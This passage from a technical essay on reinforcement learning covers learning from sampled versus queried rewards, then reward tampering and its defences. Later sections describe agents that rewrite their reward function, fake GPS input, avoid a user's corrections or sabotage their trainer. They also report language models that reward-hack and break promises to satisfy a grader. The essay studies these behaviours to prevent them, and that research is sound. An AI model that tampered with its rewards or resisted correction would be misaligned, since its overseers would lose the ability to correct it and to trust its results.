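| **B** | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 |

The agent enters A or C with equal probability and pulls levers at random while it collects data. A wrong model predicts that it always enters B. The correct model samples A or C independently of the room the agent entered, so half the time it samples the wrong room and its reward prediction is off by 1. Its average squared error is 1/2. The wrong model's reward prediction is always off by 1/2, for an average squared error of only 1/4, so training selects the wrong model however much data there is. An agent that looks at the room and then pulls the correct lever earns 1, but the wrong model predicts that this policy earns 1/2.

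Voelcker and colleagues show that this is a general problem with stochastic models. The loss adds a penalty equal to the variance of the predicted values, so it favours models that understate randomness. They correct this by drawing at least two predictions from the model, estimating the variance and subtracting it. In Jiang's example, the same subtraction lowers the correct model's loss to 1/4. This only ties it with the wrong model, because both predict the same average reward for each lever.

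Jiang's other example is deterministic. The agent moves left or right H times and earns 1 if the last move is left and 0 if it is right. A wrong model predicts the same rewards, except that it predicts 100 for moving right every time. If the agent moves at random, the observed rewards can reveal the mistake only in an episode where all H moves are to the right. With H = 30, that is about one episode in a billion. A planner using the wrong model would choose that sequence and earn nothing. Comparing predicted states with real ones would expose the error almost at once, because the wrong model's state records all earlier moves and the real environment's state doesn't.

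These counterexamples are compatible with MuZero's success. *λ-models* (2023) had already proved that MuZero's way of learning the model and the values together is biased when outcomes are random, but it points out that almost all common benchmarks are deterministic. Voelcker and colleagues also prove that a deterministic model can be enough to predict values one step ahead, even in a random environment. Jiang adds that the loss may be sound in some structured settings, such as linear systems with Gaussian noise. Still, in an unpredictable environment, it is risky for a hybrid agent to check its dynamics only against sampled rewards.

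### Changing the goal in a corridor

When the designers change the goal, a model-based agent with a written reward function can replan immediately, but an agent that only samples its rewards has to collect new samples first. Successor features can keep the number of new samples small.

The method assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features φ, such as which square the robot has just entered. It then learns two things separately:

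- reward weights w, with r = φ·w
- successor features ψ(s,a), the discounted total of each feature that the agent can expect after action a

The value of an action is Q(s,a) = ψ(s,a)·w. The weights w contain all the information about the goal, while ψ depends on the dynamics and the policy. The matrix formula in the equivalence theorem has the same structure, because the sum I + γW + γ²W² + … turns current features into expected future features before the reward weights are applied.

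Suppose the corridor robot has wandered at random, choosing left or right with equal probability, and has learned these successor features for its moves from square 3:

| Move from square 3 | Discounted visits to square 1 | Discounted visits to square 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Left** | 0.603 | 0.153 |
| **Right** | 0.153 | 0.603 |

With the charger in square 5, the weights are 0 for square 1 and 1 for square 5. Moving right is worth 0.603 and moving left 0.153, so the robot goes right. The designers then move the charger to square 1. The robot visits each end once, sees the new rewards and refits the weights to 1 for square 1 and 0 for square 5. Moving left is now worth 0.603, so the robot goes left without relearning anything about movement.

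Unlike a transition model, successor features describe what happens under one particular policy. Suppose the robot had learned them while always walking right. If it stepped left from square 3, that policy would turn it round and take it to square 5, so its successor features would predict zero visits to square 1 for either move. After the charger moved there, the robot would give both moves a value of zero, whereas a planner with a transition model would find that two steps left reach the charger. Designers can reduce the problem by storing successor features for several policies and using whichever gives the highest value.

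The features also have to include whatever the new reward depends on. If the designers decide to reward charging only at night, and no feature records the time of day, no choice of weights can represent the new reward.

### Exploring before the reward is known

A more thorough approach is to learn the dynamics well enough for any goal the designers might choose later. Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues (2020), in *Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, developed an algorithm that does this when the number of states is small enough to list. Each episode lasts H steps, and the agent proceeds as follows:

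1. For every state and time step, it invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that time, and uses an existing learning algorithm to find policies that get there.
2. It picks policies at random from this collection, runs them and records the transitions.
3. It estimates the transition probabilities by counting.
4. When somebody supplies a reward function, it plans with the estimated probabilities and collects no further data.

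The agent can ignore states that are almost impossible to reach under any policy, because they hardly affect its return. With high probability, for every reward function, the resulting policy's return is within ε of the best possible, even if an adversary chooses the function after seeing the data.

This guarantee requires about S times as many episodes as learning with one known reward, where S is the number of states. The extra data protect against rewards that happen to line up with the model's errors. Suppose an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and the agent has tried it 1,000 times. If the designers had chosen 500 of those states to reward with 1 before the agent tried the action, the estimated average reward would typically be off by less than 0.02, because errors in the individual probabilities mostly cancel out. If they choose afterwards, they could happen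 to reward exactly the states that the agent reached more often than expected, and the estimate would be too high by about 0.37.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that no algorithm can avoid this cost. When the transition probabilities may differ from step to step, reward-free exploration needs on the order of

H³ S² A / ε²

episodes, where A is the number of actions. Earlier algorithms already achieve this, apart from logarithmic factors. If the designers can name a limited set of possible reward functions in advance, S² becomes S in the leading term. Ridel and Cohen's bound has another term that still contains S², and it dominates until ε falls below about 1/(SH). For 100 states and ten steps, that means an accuracy of 0.001, so the saving may not show up at ordinary accuracies.

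Problems with more states need stronger assumptions. *On Reward-Free Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2020) assumes that the transitions and rewards are linear in d features. Its algorithm then needs about d³H⁶/ε² episodes, regardless of the number of states. If only the optimal value function is linear in the features, the number of episodes needed can grow exponentially.

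Reward-free exploration solves only part of a hybrid agent's problem, because its last step requires the complete reward function. Jin and colleagues write that learning the reward is "typically not the statistical barrier", since an agent that has visited every important state and action often enough to learn the transitions has also had enough chances to learn the rewards. That is true if each visit reveals a reward, but exploration can't reveal ratings that passengers never gave or a goal that the designers chose after it ended.

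### What sampled rewards contain

A sampled reward also has the advantage of reflecting causes that nobody has modelled. Suppose the charger in square 1 runs on a generator in another building, which works on 70% of days. An engineer writing the reward function by hand would have to know about the generator, but the robot simply receives 1 on some days and 0 on others, and its average reward there settles near 0.7.

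Its rewards are noisy, however, and Timor and colleagues calculated what noise does to REINFORCE, a classic model-free method. REINFORCE runs the policy K times and estimates its gradient, the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to increase the return:

gradient estimate = average over runs of Σ ∇ log π(a|s) × G

The sum is over the steps of a run, and G is the return, the discounted reward from each step onwards. An action followed by a high return becomes more likely.

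Timor and colleagues suppose that the agent observes each reward plus an error η with mean zero and variance σ². The errors are independent of one another and of the states and actions so far. They prove that the gradient estimate is still correct on average and that

variance ≤ variance without noise + σ² H W² / [K (1 − γ)²]

where H is the length of a run and W² measures how sharply the action probabilities respond to changes in θ. If σ² = 0.21, H = 10, W² = 1 and γ = 0.9, the added term is 2.1 for 100 runs and 0.021 for 10,000. Noise therefore makes learning slower but doesn't push the policy in a wrong direction.

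The generator doesn't quite meet these conditions, because its noise affects only one square and a breakdown may last several days. The errors would still cancel out over many months, but the variance could be larger than the formula gives.

When people supply the rewards, designers can pay to reduce noise, for example by asking several raters. Timor and colleagues show that the noise adds variance proportional to c × σ²(c), where c is the cost of labelling one run and σ²(c) is the label variance at that cost. Two raters cost twice as much as one and halve the label variance, so the product stays the same. One rater may then be better if the runs themselves are cheap, because the money saved pays for more runs, which also reduce the variance unrelated to labels. An expert who charges twice as much but has a quarter of the variance is worth the price. If part of the noise remains at any price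 and the rest is inversely proportional to cost, the cheapest labels are best.

### Errors that averaging cannot remove

The result is very different when the errors are systematic. Let b(s,a) be a bias that raises or lowers the reward by the same amount every time the agent takes action a in state s, and let B be the total discounted bias that a policy collects on average. Timor and colleagues show that

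average squared error of the gradient = variance / K + ‖∇B‖²

More runs reduce the sampling error in the estimated reward but leave its bias unchanged. Suppose a delivery robot can ring the doorbell, which has a true average reward of 0.4, or leave the parcel quietly, which has a true average reward of 0.5. If raters overrate ringing by 0.2, the robot will learn to ring, and a million more ratings will only make it more certain. If they overrated both actions by 0.2, the robot would still learn to leave the parcel quietly, because the bias wouldn't change which action scored higher.

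Fitting a reward model turns some of the noise into bias. If the model is fitted to a few unlucky samples of a state's reward, it repeats the same error in every imagined rollout that visits that state, and the agent needs new real samples to correct it. A value function fitted to the same samples has a similar problem, though ULD and Q-learning keep updating it with real rewards.

### What an average leaves out

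An unbiased average can still be far from the reward in a particular case, as it was for the car that couldn't tell Ana from Ben. Suppose the corridor has a weaker charger in square 5 that always gives 0.6, and a light in square 3 shows whether the generator is working. A robot that ignores the light always goes to square 1 and earns 0.7 per run on average, before discounting. A robot that records its rewards separately for light on and light off learns that square 1 gives 1 when the light is on and 0 when it is off. It goes to square 5 when the light is off and earns 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.88 on average, without a model of the generator or a written reward function.

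## How the source of reward shapes what an agent is motivated to do

A sampled reward depends on whatever caused it, and the agent itself can be one of the causes. Suppose a program awards the delivery robot 1 point per parcel, and the robot sends the program a garbled message that happens to raise the award to 100 points. The robot can now learn from its recorded rewards that sending this message is worth far more than a quick delivery. If the robot maximises the rewards it expects to receive, it has a reason to send the message again as soon as someone resets the program.

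Everitt and colleagues distinguish two ways to tamper with a reward. An agent can change the reward function, as the robot does here, or it can falsify the information that the reward function receives, for example by sticking a picture of a parcel in front of the door scanner. Most of their examples are hypothetical, but one comes from experiments on rats in the 1950s. Rats that could press a button to stimulate their brains' pleasure centre became addicted and forgot to eat.

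### Scoring the future with today's reward function

Everitt and colleagues write the reward as R(s; Θ), where Θ stands for the settings of the reward function, such as the number of points per parcel. The settings can change, so Θₜ means the settings at time t. An ordinary agent that makes a decision at time k maximises

Σ R(sₜ; Θₜ)

over the future steps t. It scores each future state with the reward function that will be in force by then. The alternative is to maximise

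Σ R(sₜ; Θₖ)

which scores every future state with the reward function in force now. Everitt and colleagues call this current-RF optimisation, where RF stands for reward function. They credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite their own code.

Suppose the robot has an hour and considers two plans. In plan A it delivers ten parcels. In plan B it spends half the hour raising the award to 100 points per parcel and then delivers five parcels. An ordinary agent expects 10 points from plan A and 500 from plan B, so it tampers. A current-RF agent scores both plans at today's rate of 1 point per parcel, which gives 10 for plan A and 5 for plan B, so it chooses plan A.

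This calculation requires query access because the robot has to find out what today's program would award for five parcels in an imagined future where the real program has changed. It can't learn this from sampled rewards, since each sample comes from the program as it was at the time.

### Five agents among rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues compare several designs in a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. At each step, it observes the reward

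Θ_diamond × (diamonds in the goal area) + Θ_rock × (rocks in the goal area)

where each setting is either +1 or −1. The designers want diamonds, but the initial settings reward rocks by mistake. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings itself. Everitt and colleagues work out what the best agent of each design would do:

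| Agent | What it does | What it collects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary agent** | Sets both settings to +1 | Rocks and diamonds |
| **Current-RF agent that plans for changes to its settings** | Avoids the user and both switches | Rocks |
| **Current-RF agent that ignores such changes** | Neither avoids the user nor touches the switches | Diamonds |
| **Agent that learns the intended reward directly** | Visits the user as soon as possible | Diamonds |
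| **Agent that predicts what the user would have chosen** | Uses the settings it would have had under a safe policy | Diamonds |

Suppose one diamond and two rocks all fit into the goal area. The ordinary agent then observes a reward of 3 per step, although the intended reward is 1 − 2 = −1. The agent that collects only rocks observes 2 and earns an intended reward of −2. For the agents that collect only the diamond, the observed and intended rewards are both 1.

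The two current-RF agents start with the same faulty settings but treat the user differently. The one that plans for changes foresees that visiting the user would make it collect diamonds from then on. Its current settings score diamonds at −1, so it stays away. The other agent plans as if it will always pursue its current settings, so the prospect of a correction doesn't affect how it values its plans. It heads for the rocks, lets the user correct it on the way and switches to diamonds. For the same reason, it would have no reason to seek out the user if the user stood somewhere else.

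Everitt and colleagues think the choice between these two designs depends on whether protecting the reward function from accidents is more important than letting people change it. The agent that learns the intended reward directly seeks out corrections, provided the designers have correctly specified how the user's feedback relates to what the user wants. But it could go too far, for example by forcefully interrogating the user.

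The results for both current-RF agents rest on assumptions that can fail:

- The reward function doesn't affect the world except through the agent's actions. If others can read it, the agent may want to change it to convince them that it will cooperate.
- Rewards depend on the state of the world and not on the settings themselves. If today's reward function gave points for having a high setting, the agent would want to raise it.
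- The settings carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent may tamper with them because the user's reaction would reveal something useful. Only the agent that plans for changes needs this assumption.

Current-RF optimisation also doesn't improve a bad reward function. If the user's corrected settings had rewarded the wrong thing, the agent that accepts corrections would have pursued that instead.

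### Converting existing algorithms

In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter expect that designers could convert most model-based algorithms into current-RF agents fairly easily, but that model-free algorithms "may pose more of a challenge". They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that a model-based agent already produces imagined states, so designers only have to change the function that scores them. A model-free agent has no imagined states to score, and its learned values already include any inflated rewards it has received.

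Their own experiment nevertheless used a model-free agent. In this version of the grid, the agent can push a word that determines whether rocks or diamonds count, and there are more rocks than diamonds. An ordinary agent soon learned to push the word and collect rocks. The current-RF agent learned two value functions, one for the number of rocks in the goal area and one for the number of diamonds, and maximised whichever one the current rule rewarded. It didn't tamper with the rule, and it collected less reward than the ordinary agent but did much better at gathering diamonds. Like successor features, this method works only if the designers know in advance which quantities the reward might depend on.

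*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL* (2020) takes another approach, decoupled approval, which suits model-free agents. Suppose an agent can work, which deserves a score of 1, or press a button, which deserves 0 but adds 10 to the supervisor's next score. Ordinary training gives the button 10 and work 1. A decoupled agent performs one action but asks the supervisor to score another, which it draws independently. If it presses the button and asks about work, work gets the extra 10. The button is equally likely to distort the score of either action, so on average both scores rise by the same amount and work stays ahead by 1.

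In a simulated 3D environment designed to study tampering, agents trained with standard algorithms tampered, while those trained with decoupled versions of policy gradient and Q-learning did not and still performed the task well. Decoupling requires the supervisor to judge actions the agent hasn't taken, so it is also a form of query access, although the agent queries a person instead of a program.

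### Learning the reward from samples that may be corrupt

A hybrid agent can query only a reward model that it has fitted to its own samples. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent trained on step-by-step rewards can learn that tampering increases its reward, whether it is model-based or model-free. Before the garbled message, the delivery robot's reward model predicts 1 point per parcel, and plan B scores 5. Once the robot has trained on samples from the altered program, the model predicts 100 points per parcel whenever the setting is 100. Plan B then scores 500, because the robot still evaluates plans with its current reward model, which now predicts the tampered signal.

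Designers could stop updating the reward model before any tampering occurs, but then they couldn't correct it. The samples can also be ambiguous even without tampering. For example, one reward function might count the parcels that reach customers, and another might count the points that the program awards. As long as the program works properly, both functions give the same reward on every training sample, so more samples of the same kind won't distinguish them. Their rewards differ only once the agent can alter the program.

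Sometimes the designers have the exact reward function as code but use it only to produce samples. They could instead build the code into the agent. For example, a planner like MuZero could use the code to compute rewards and learn everything else. This works if the agent can predict the code's inputs, but nobody has such code for rewards that depend on, for example, whether a customer will be pleased with a delivery.

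Some researchers think an agent should have direct access to its reward function, because an agent that has to learn it may end up pursuing the reward signal itself. Others reply that the agent has to learn what pleases people, since nobody can write that down. The first group concedes that hard-coding the reward is risky too, and Knox and colleagues found flaws in hand-written driving rewards that support this.

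Everitt and colleagues consider the implemented reward function easy to provide, because it is usually a program on a nearby computer that accepts any input. The sensors are harder to query, since their input is the state of the world. The difficult part is the intended reward, which the agent never observes. Everitt and colleagues don't argue that rewards are harder to learn than transitions.

### A car that fakes its position

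An agent that can query its reward function can still falsify the function's input. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that discovers a bug in its GPS receiver, uses it to appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. If the car's reward function only checks the GPS reading, current-RF optimisation doesn't help, because today's reward function also gives full reward to a future in which the GPS falsely shows the destination.

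Bill Hibbard proposed a remedy in 2012, which is to base the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its raw observations. Suppose a car is waiting in fog and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is already at the station. A working GPS shows "station" with a probability of 0.95 if the car is there and 0.001 if it isn't. If the display shows "station", Bayes' rule raises the car's belief to

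(0.95 × 0.01) / (0.95 × 0.01 + 0.001 × 0.99) ≈ 0.91

If the car has triggered the bug, the display shows "station" wherever the car is. Both probabilities are then 1, so the belief stays at 1%. A car with a belief-based reward therefore gains nothing by triggering a bug it understands. It could still be fooled by a bug it doesn't know about, but it would have no reason to trigger that one on purpose.

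The agent also has no reason to deceive itself, because it judges a plan by what it now believes the plan would do to the world, not by what it would believe afterwards. However, the agent's planner may exploit errors in the transition model and find plans that work in the model but not in the world. Everitt and colleagues suspect that this is less dangerous than other kinds of tampering, because it usually makes the agent ineffective.

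Belief-based rewards create a new difficulty because the reward function has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. One learned model might represent 90% confidence in state 1 as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). An unchanged reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour.

The beliefs must also track progress on the task. Training a model to predict observations encourages it to track only things that might affect a future observation. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its camera lens. It can also clear the lens, so the model has to track where the real diamonds are to predict well. If no observation could distinguish a real diamond from a fake one, belief-based rewards wouldn't help. Kosoy's requirement that some experiment reveal the reward excludes the same cases.

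### Screening each new experience

Everitt and colleagues left it to others to turn these principles into practical algorithms. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, do this for agents that learn their reward function from samples. Their method, MCVL, treats each new record (s, a, r, s') as a proposal to change what the agent values. It adds a reward model to an ordinary model-free learner, either DDQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, or TD3, which controls continuous movements. The agent first trains on records that contain no reward hacking. It then screens each new record as follows:

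1. It compares the reward in the record with its reward model's prediction. If they are close, it keeps the record.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new record and one without.
3. It simulates the behaviour of both copies and scores it using its present reward model and value function.
4. It keeps the record if the copy trained with it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the record and restarts the episode.

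The score of a simulated run adds up the predicted rewards R̂ for n steps and uses the value function for everything after that:

score = Σ γᵗ R̂(sₜ,aₜ) + γⁿ Q(sₙ,aₙ)

In the Box Moving test, the agent moves a box by stepping on arrows, and the designers want the box to go up. A faulty cell at the bottom gives an extra 5 points, and the highest-scoring way to collect them moves the box down. When the agent first receives the 5 points, a copy of the agent trains on the record of that event and learns to move the box down. The current reward model scores this behaviour poorly, so the agent discards the record. In a variant where collecting the bonus doesn't interfere with moving the box up, the agent keeps such records and learns the best policy. A simpler rule that discards every surprising reward performed worse in the original test because it also discarded useful information.

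The comparison requires enough training to change the copies' behaviour. In Box Moving, the copies trained for 500 updates. With a single update, their behaviour hardly differed, and by the time it did, the agent's own reward model and value function already favoured the hack.

Opryshko and colleagues tested MCVL on four grids and three simulated robots, with ten runs each. The ordinary learners exploited the faults, while MCVL ended up with about the same intended reward as agents trained on the intended reward. In Box Moving, 300 steps of initial training were enough for every run to avoid the hack, but without any initial training MCVL did no better than the ordinary learner. Screening made the robots' training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long. A HalfCheetah run took 272 minutes instead of 65.

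### How much the screening adds

Opryshko and colleagues also tested a much simpler method, in which they froze the reward model after the initial training and let the agent learn from its predictions without any screening. Surprisingly, these agents matched those trained on the intended reward in five of the seven tasks.

The agent with the frozen reward model failed badly in Absent Supervisor, a grid where the shortest route crosses a punishment cell. The observed reward includes the penalty only when a supervisor is present, but the designers never want the agent to cross. In nine of ten runs, the agent with the frozen model did worse than the worst agent trained on the intended reward. In one run with a simulated four-legged robot, the policy found behaviour to which the frozen model assigned far too much reward, and the policy's real performance collapsed. Screening is therefore most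 useful where the initial data leave the reward model with errors that the agent can exploit.

Opryshko and colleagues also prove a guarantee. If the score of each copy is within ε of its true return under the intended reward, keeping a record never leaves the trained copy more than 2ε worse off than discarding it would. With exact dynamics and enough simulated runs,

ε ≤ ε_R (1 − γⁿ) / (1 − γ) + γⁿ ε_Q

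where ε_R and ε_Q are the largest errors of the reward model and the value function. With the usual grid settings, γ = 0.95 and n = 30, the bound is about 15.7 ε_R + 0.21 ε_Q. An error of 0.01 in the reward model and 0.5 in the value function would give an ε of about 0.26, so a single accepted record could cost up to 0.53. Both errors are relative to the intended reward, which the agent never sees, so it can't check whether the guarantee applies.

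The method depends on the initial records. For the grids, the researchers collected them in versions without the fault, which requires knowing the fault in advance. For the robots, random movements were enough because they rarely triggered the faults. MCVL also can't reject a hack that its reward model already scores highly. Opryshko and colleagues give the example of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which an agent repeatedly collected the same bonuses instead of finishing the course. If the reward model has learned to score the bonuses highly, screening won't stop this.

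MCVL's learner was model-free, but it still needed a transition model or a simulator to screen its experience, which fits the expectation that model-free agents are harder to convert. In Tomato Watering, stepping into a bucket makes every tomato look watered. MCVL avoided the bucket only because the researchers gave it a transition model that tracked the real tomatoes, much as belief-based rewards require. In nearly all the other tests, it scored the copies with the true dynamics, though a learned model worked just as well in Box Moving.

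### How rewards become desires

The ordinary agent discussed so far tries to maximise its future observed reward, but a trained agent may want something else. In an earlier post, *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes describes a model-based agent that has no query access and learns both a reward model and a value function from experience. Byrnes calls the preferences in these functions the agent's desires, which the learning algorithm edits. For example, if the agent gives an outcome 10 points of desire but receives a reward of −5, the algorithm makes whatever the agent was thinking about less desirable.

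When such an agent plans, it pursues what it currently wants. It wants the reward signal for its own sake only if the demon has made the signal desirable. Researchers call this wireheading, after the electrodes in the rats' brains. Byrnes distinguishes a weak drive, in which the agent wants more reward, other things being equal, from a strong drive, in which it wants only reward, and thinks nearly all people have at most the weak drive.

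Byrnes gives several reasons why the drive might be weak or absent. The demon may mainly credit thoughts that come slightly before the reward, when the agent isn't yet thinking about the signal. Earlier desires also tend to persist. Suppose a child eats sweets for the first time and gets a reward of 1 after expecting 0. The error of 1 makes sweets desirable. After enough sweets, the child expects 1, so the error falls to zero. Years later, the child learns that certain brain signals predict the same reward. This produces no new error, so the demon doesn't make the brain signals desirable. On the other hand, learning may be biased towards simple patterns in the agent's inputs, and Byrnes is unsure what effect this would have.

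An agent that doesn't want reward for its own sake can still be dangerous. If it understands that the demon will change its desires, it has a reason to sabotage the demon, just as the rock-collecting agent avoids the user. Byrnes calls the design "just awful" but thinks people may build it anyway because it works, as the human brain shows.

As one improvement, Byrnes suggests letting the demon edit only a set of predictions, such as how much food a plan will provide. A simple formula, which the designers can read and immediately change, then combines the predictions into a desire. A brain seems to do something similar when it gives plans that lead to food a high score during hunger and a low score after a large meal. The separate value functions for rocks and diamonds have the same structure.

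### Do trained agents aim at reward?

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained model-free agents usually do not pursue reward itself. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. For example, such an agent would rather get the reward for eating pizza without eating any than eat the pizza and get no reward.

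REINFORCE uses the return to adjust the policy, but the policy doesn't need to represent the return. If the delivery robot has earned all its points by delivering parcels, training has strengthened whatever made it deliver parcels. It hasn't strengthened a habit of altering the program, because the robot has never done that. Turner added a note in 2023 that the post addresses model-free policy-gradient methods such as REINFORCE and PPO. This argument is weaker for a planner that explicitly searches for states with a high predicted reward.

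A gap between observed and intended reward doesn't show that an agent aims at reward. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) placed language models in text versions of grids such as Absent Supervisor. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini had an average observed reward of 28.09 in Absent Supervisor and an intended reward of 13.39. But all the models tended to take the route through the punishment cell whether or not the supervisor was present, and their prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the rewards, so they were probably just taking the shortest route. Training smaller models with reinforcement learning widened the gap. Çağatan and Zhao think this happened because the models settled on a rewarding strategy before they had found the safe one, which fits Turner's account that reward strengthens what an agent already does.

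Direct reward tampering by language models appears to be rare. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews an experiment by Denison and colleagues in which models were trained on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks. The models went on to rewrite their own reward function in less than 1% of trials, but further training against such behaviour didn't eliminate it. The review rates this as weak evidence because the training was artificial.

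Language models also differ from the delivery robot in that they learn about rewards and graders from text before reinforcement learning begins. Training can therefore reinforce thoughts about them from the start, which weakens Turner's argument. Turner has since accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce a true reward optimizer.

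*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) tested whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards completing tasks and company leaders who prefer honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then faced a programming task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

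| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| **Early version** | 40% | 24% |
| **Late version** | 87% | 9% |

The effect of the belief about the grader grew from 16 to 78 percentage points over the run. In 14 sets of coding tests, the models also became more likely to follow the grader's preferred style over that of users or developers. Their choices between other authorities changed much less.

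When the grader rewarded honesty, the late version usually gave up the task to satisfy it, which comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimizer. But the models didn't interfere with the grading, and Højmark and colleagues deliberately count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. In another model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points after training that taught it to cheat on tests.
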